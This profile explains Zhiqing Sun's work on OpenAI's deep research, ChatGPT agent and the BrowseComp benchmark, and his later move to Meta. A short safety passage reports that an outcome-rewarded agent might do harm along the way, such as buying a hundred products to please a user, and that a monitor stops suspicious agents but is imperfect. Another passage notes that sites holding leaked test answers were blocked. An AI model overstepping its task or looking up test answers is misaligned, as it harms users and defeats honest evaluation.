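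Sun was a research scientist in post-training, the stages of training that come after a model has learned to predict text, according to his speaker biography for OpenAI's online forum (OpenAI, 2025). He and Fulford presented deep research there in March 2025. The biography also mentions an internship at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, in addition to those at Google Brain and the MIT-IBM lab.

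### Deep research

Deep research builds on o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. The method worked well for maths, science and code. Fulford said at the forum that the team wondered whether it would also work for tasks many people do at work, such as browsing, combining sources and analysing data.

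Sun explained that training the model, a version of o3, required tools and a collection of tasks on which it could practise using them. One tool was a simplified browser in which the model could search, click links and scroll. The other ran code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. The model alternated between reasoning and using the tools. It could plan a search, read a page, search again if something was missing, and then run a calculation on the results.

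In one training task that Sun showed, the model had to find a paper presented between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The first two authors had to be at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. An ordinary search is unlikely to find it. Sun suggested that the model might write a program to collect all the papers from those years, extract the authors' names, and look up where each author worked at the time. That could take many steps, but the answer is a single title, which is easy to check.

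Sun contrasted this with earlier search products, which gathered information in one pass, and with systems that depend on the model following written instructions. IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI reveals how deep research transforms inquiry* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We directly optimise the model to actively learn from the feedback". The training rewards the outcome of the whole attempt, so the model can learn to correct errors or change strategy without anyone writing a rule for it. But a report takes 5 to 30 minutes, while ChatGPT's ordinary search replies almost at once.

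On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, the model behind deep research scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for o1. Deep research could browse and run code during the test, and OpenAI's table doesn't list those tools for the other models, so the gap probably overstates the difference in reasoning. On GAIA, which tests practical questions that require browsing and other tools, deep research scored 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% when OpenAI combined 64 attempts, compared with a previous best of 63.6%. Many GAIA answers had leaked onto the web, so OpenAI blocked several sites to stop the model from looking them up.

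OpenAI warned at the launch that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. These faults are harder to detect in a long report than in a one-line answer. Fulford told the forum that the team didn't necessarily know whether the model's work on medical questions was accurate, and that it was useful to see experts check it.

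### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had released the Computer-Using Agent ten days before deep research, as the model behind a product called Operator. It takes a screenshot as input, reasons about the next step, clicks, scrolls or types, and then repeats this with a new screenshot. This lets it use websites and programs made for people without a special connection to each one. On OSWorld, a test of general computer use, it completed 38.1% of the tasks, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people.

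The model was also sensitive to wording. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a request to find a London concert hall for 150 people. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, but in 3 of 10 without those hints.

Operator could handle buttons and forms but was less good at reading long articles, and deep research had the opposite problem. Chu said in the Sequoia interview that many people were asking Operator to research a trip and then book it. Sun said the deep research team had always wanted a real browser, which would load content that their simplified browser could not reach. The two groups merged. By their own estimates, deep research had three or four researchers for most of its existence, and the computer-use team had about six to eight.

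OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, or to analyse three competitors and make a slide deck. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model belongs to the same family as o3. It has a fast text browser, a visual browser that it operates by clicking, and a terminal for running code, and it can connect to services such as Google Drive. The visual browser took over Operator's main functions, according to the release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

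All these tools run on the same virtual machine, a simulated computer, and share its files. If the model downloads a spreadsheet in the browser, it can open it in the terminal and put the results into slides. Sun said that OpenAI trained the model on hard tasks that required these tools, and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently. Chu added that OpenAI mostly let the model work out when to use each tool. For a restaurant booking, Sun expected it to start with the text browser and then switch to the visual one to look at photos of the food and check for free tables.

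Long tasks can involve more text than a model can process at once. Sun said the agent gets past this limit by documenting its work as it goes, which lets it continue for longer without human help. Chu had recently seen it work on one task for an hour.

Sun considered keeping the training stable one of the biggest difficulties. Deep research had used only a browser and Python, which the team knew well, while the agent needed a whole computer for every attempt. He described "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines" running at once and visiting the internet, and said training sometimes failed. Chu put the number at "thousands of VMs, maybe", so the actual scale is unclear.

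When the interviewers asked about safety, Fulford said the agent could complete a task and still do harm along the way, for example by buying a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user liked one. A reward based only on the final result could fail to penalize this, much as an outcome reward model can give a high score to a solution that contains a bad step but ends in the right answer. Chu described a monitor that watches the agent and stops it if something looks suspicious, and acknowledged that it would not catch everything.

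Fulford had also presented the safety work at the forum in March, so neither event shows Sun's own view of AI risk. The closest he has come to stating one is the warning about systems beyond human supervision in the 2024 paper on easy-to-hard generalization that he wrote with six co-authors.

### BrowseComp

In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information on the web. IQ Wiki credits Sun with helping to create it and reports that he compared it to mathematics and programming competitions. Such competitions test a skill under controlled conditions but leave out much of the work in those fields.

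The test has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote them to be hard to answer but have short, easily verified answers. Sun's example of the conference paper has the same form. BrowseComp's developers also confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of deep research could solve the questions.

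ChatGPT agent scored 68.9% at its release in July 2025, which Neowin's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT agent that can complete tasks using its own computer* reported as a new record. Deep research scored 51.5% and o3 49.7%, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent to Automate Online Tasks and Enhance Productivity*. These scores are well over a year old and don't show what agents can do in late 2026. They also come from an unusual set of questions, which excluded any that OpenAI's earlier models could solve. That screening made the test harder for similar models, but not necessarily as much harder for other companies' models.

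Running all 1,266 questions is expensive, especially for universities, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a version with 120 questions, half for developing an agent and half for testing it. Both versions measure whether an agent finds the right fact, but not whether it can write a balanced report or cite its sources correctly, which is most of what people use deep research for.

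### Sun's views on training agents

Asked what the team had learned about reinforcement learning, Sun said that it can make a model reliably better at a task "as long as you can grade this task". By grading, he meant judging whether the model did well after it delivers a result. He also found it "pretty magical" that the same algorithm had worked for o1's reasoning, then deep research, and then an agent that uses a computer.

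Sun's doctoral work was about tasks that people cannot grade. He did not connect his condition to that work in the interview, but the problem he studied arises when the condition isn't met. The conference-paper task avoids this problem because the trainers already have the answer, so they don't need a reward model like the one in his easy-to-hard paper.

Sun said that some of the agent's training tasks required a whole article, but he did not explain how OpenAI graded those. An article has no single correct answer to compare it with, so someone or something has to judge its quality. Fulford's remark about medical reports shows that even the people who build the system can find this difficult. The success of deep research is therefore good evidence for Sun's claim about tasks with checkable answers, but it is little help in working out how to train a model when the grader may be wrong.

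Sun also argued for training one general agent rather than many specialists because, in his view, skills learned in research, computer use and making slides carry over to one another. He accepted that a finished product might still give the model a specific role through custom instructions. Fulford and Chu also leaned toward a general agent, though Fulford noted that people disagree on this.

OpenAI's scores are consistent with that view. ChatGPT agent beat deep research on BrowseComp. On WebArena, a test of everyday web tasks, it scored 65.4%, compared with 62.9% for a version of the Computer-Using Agent based on o3. But ChatGPT agent also had more tools than deep research, and a visual browser could help with BrowseComp even if no skills transferred. To isolate the effect of skill transfer, OpenAI would have to train specialist agents with the same tools and similar computing power.

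Sun also said the agent had outperformed the human baseline on a data science test and was "in some sense" superhuman at some research tasks. Neowin reported that it beat people by a significant margin on DSBench, a data science test. On WebArena, however, it still scored well below the human score of 78.2%. Fulford called picking a date from a calendar the hardest task.

### The move to Meta

Sun left OpenAI for Meta in July 2025, according to Yahoo Finance's *12 executives, researchers, others who left OpenAI in 2025*, a list first published by Business Insider. IQ Wiki gives July 1, though its exact days are unreliable. Sequoia still introduced Sun as a member of OpenAI's team in an interview published on July 22, but they probably recorded it before the launch on July 17, because Fulford talks about what the team would discover "when we release the model".

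He joined Meta during an expensive recruiting campaign. Meta had created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub. The Information reported that by early July Meta had hired 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI, at a likely cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to a break-in at home, according to Fortune (2025). More than a dozen former OpenAI employees joined Meta's AI unit within two months, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

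The deep research team lost three of the eleven people at the top of OpenAI's credits, which list two research leads and nine "foundational contributors". Besides Sun, these were the foundational contributors Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung. Both were leaving for Meta in mid-July, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025). OpenAI kept developing the product, and in February 2026 it let users restrict searches to trusted sites and interrupt a search in progress.

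In July 2026, about a year after he joined Meta, Sun wrote on his X profile that he led agent research in TBD Lab, a small core group within the company's superintelligence organisation. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that another early recruit, Ethan Knight, had left TBD Lab within weeks of joining, and that two other researchers had left the wider organisation. Sun's profile does not show which systems he has worked on, so it is not evidence that he contributed to any of Meta's Muse models.
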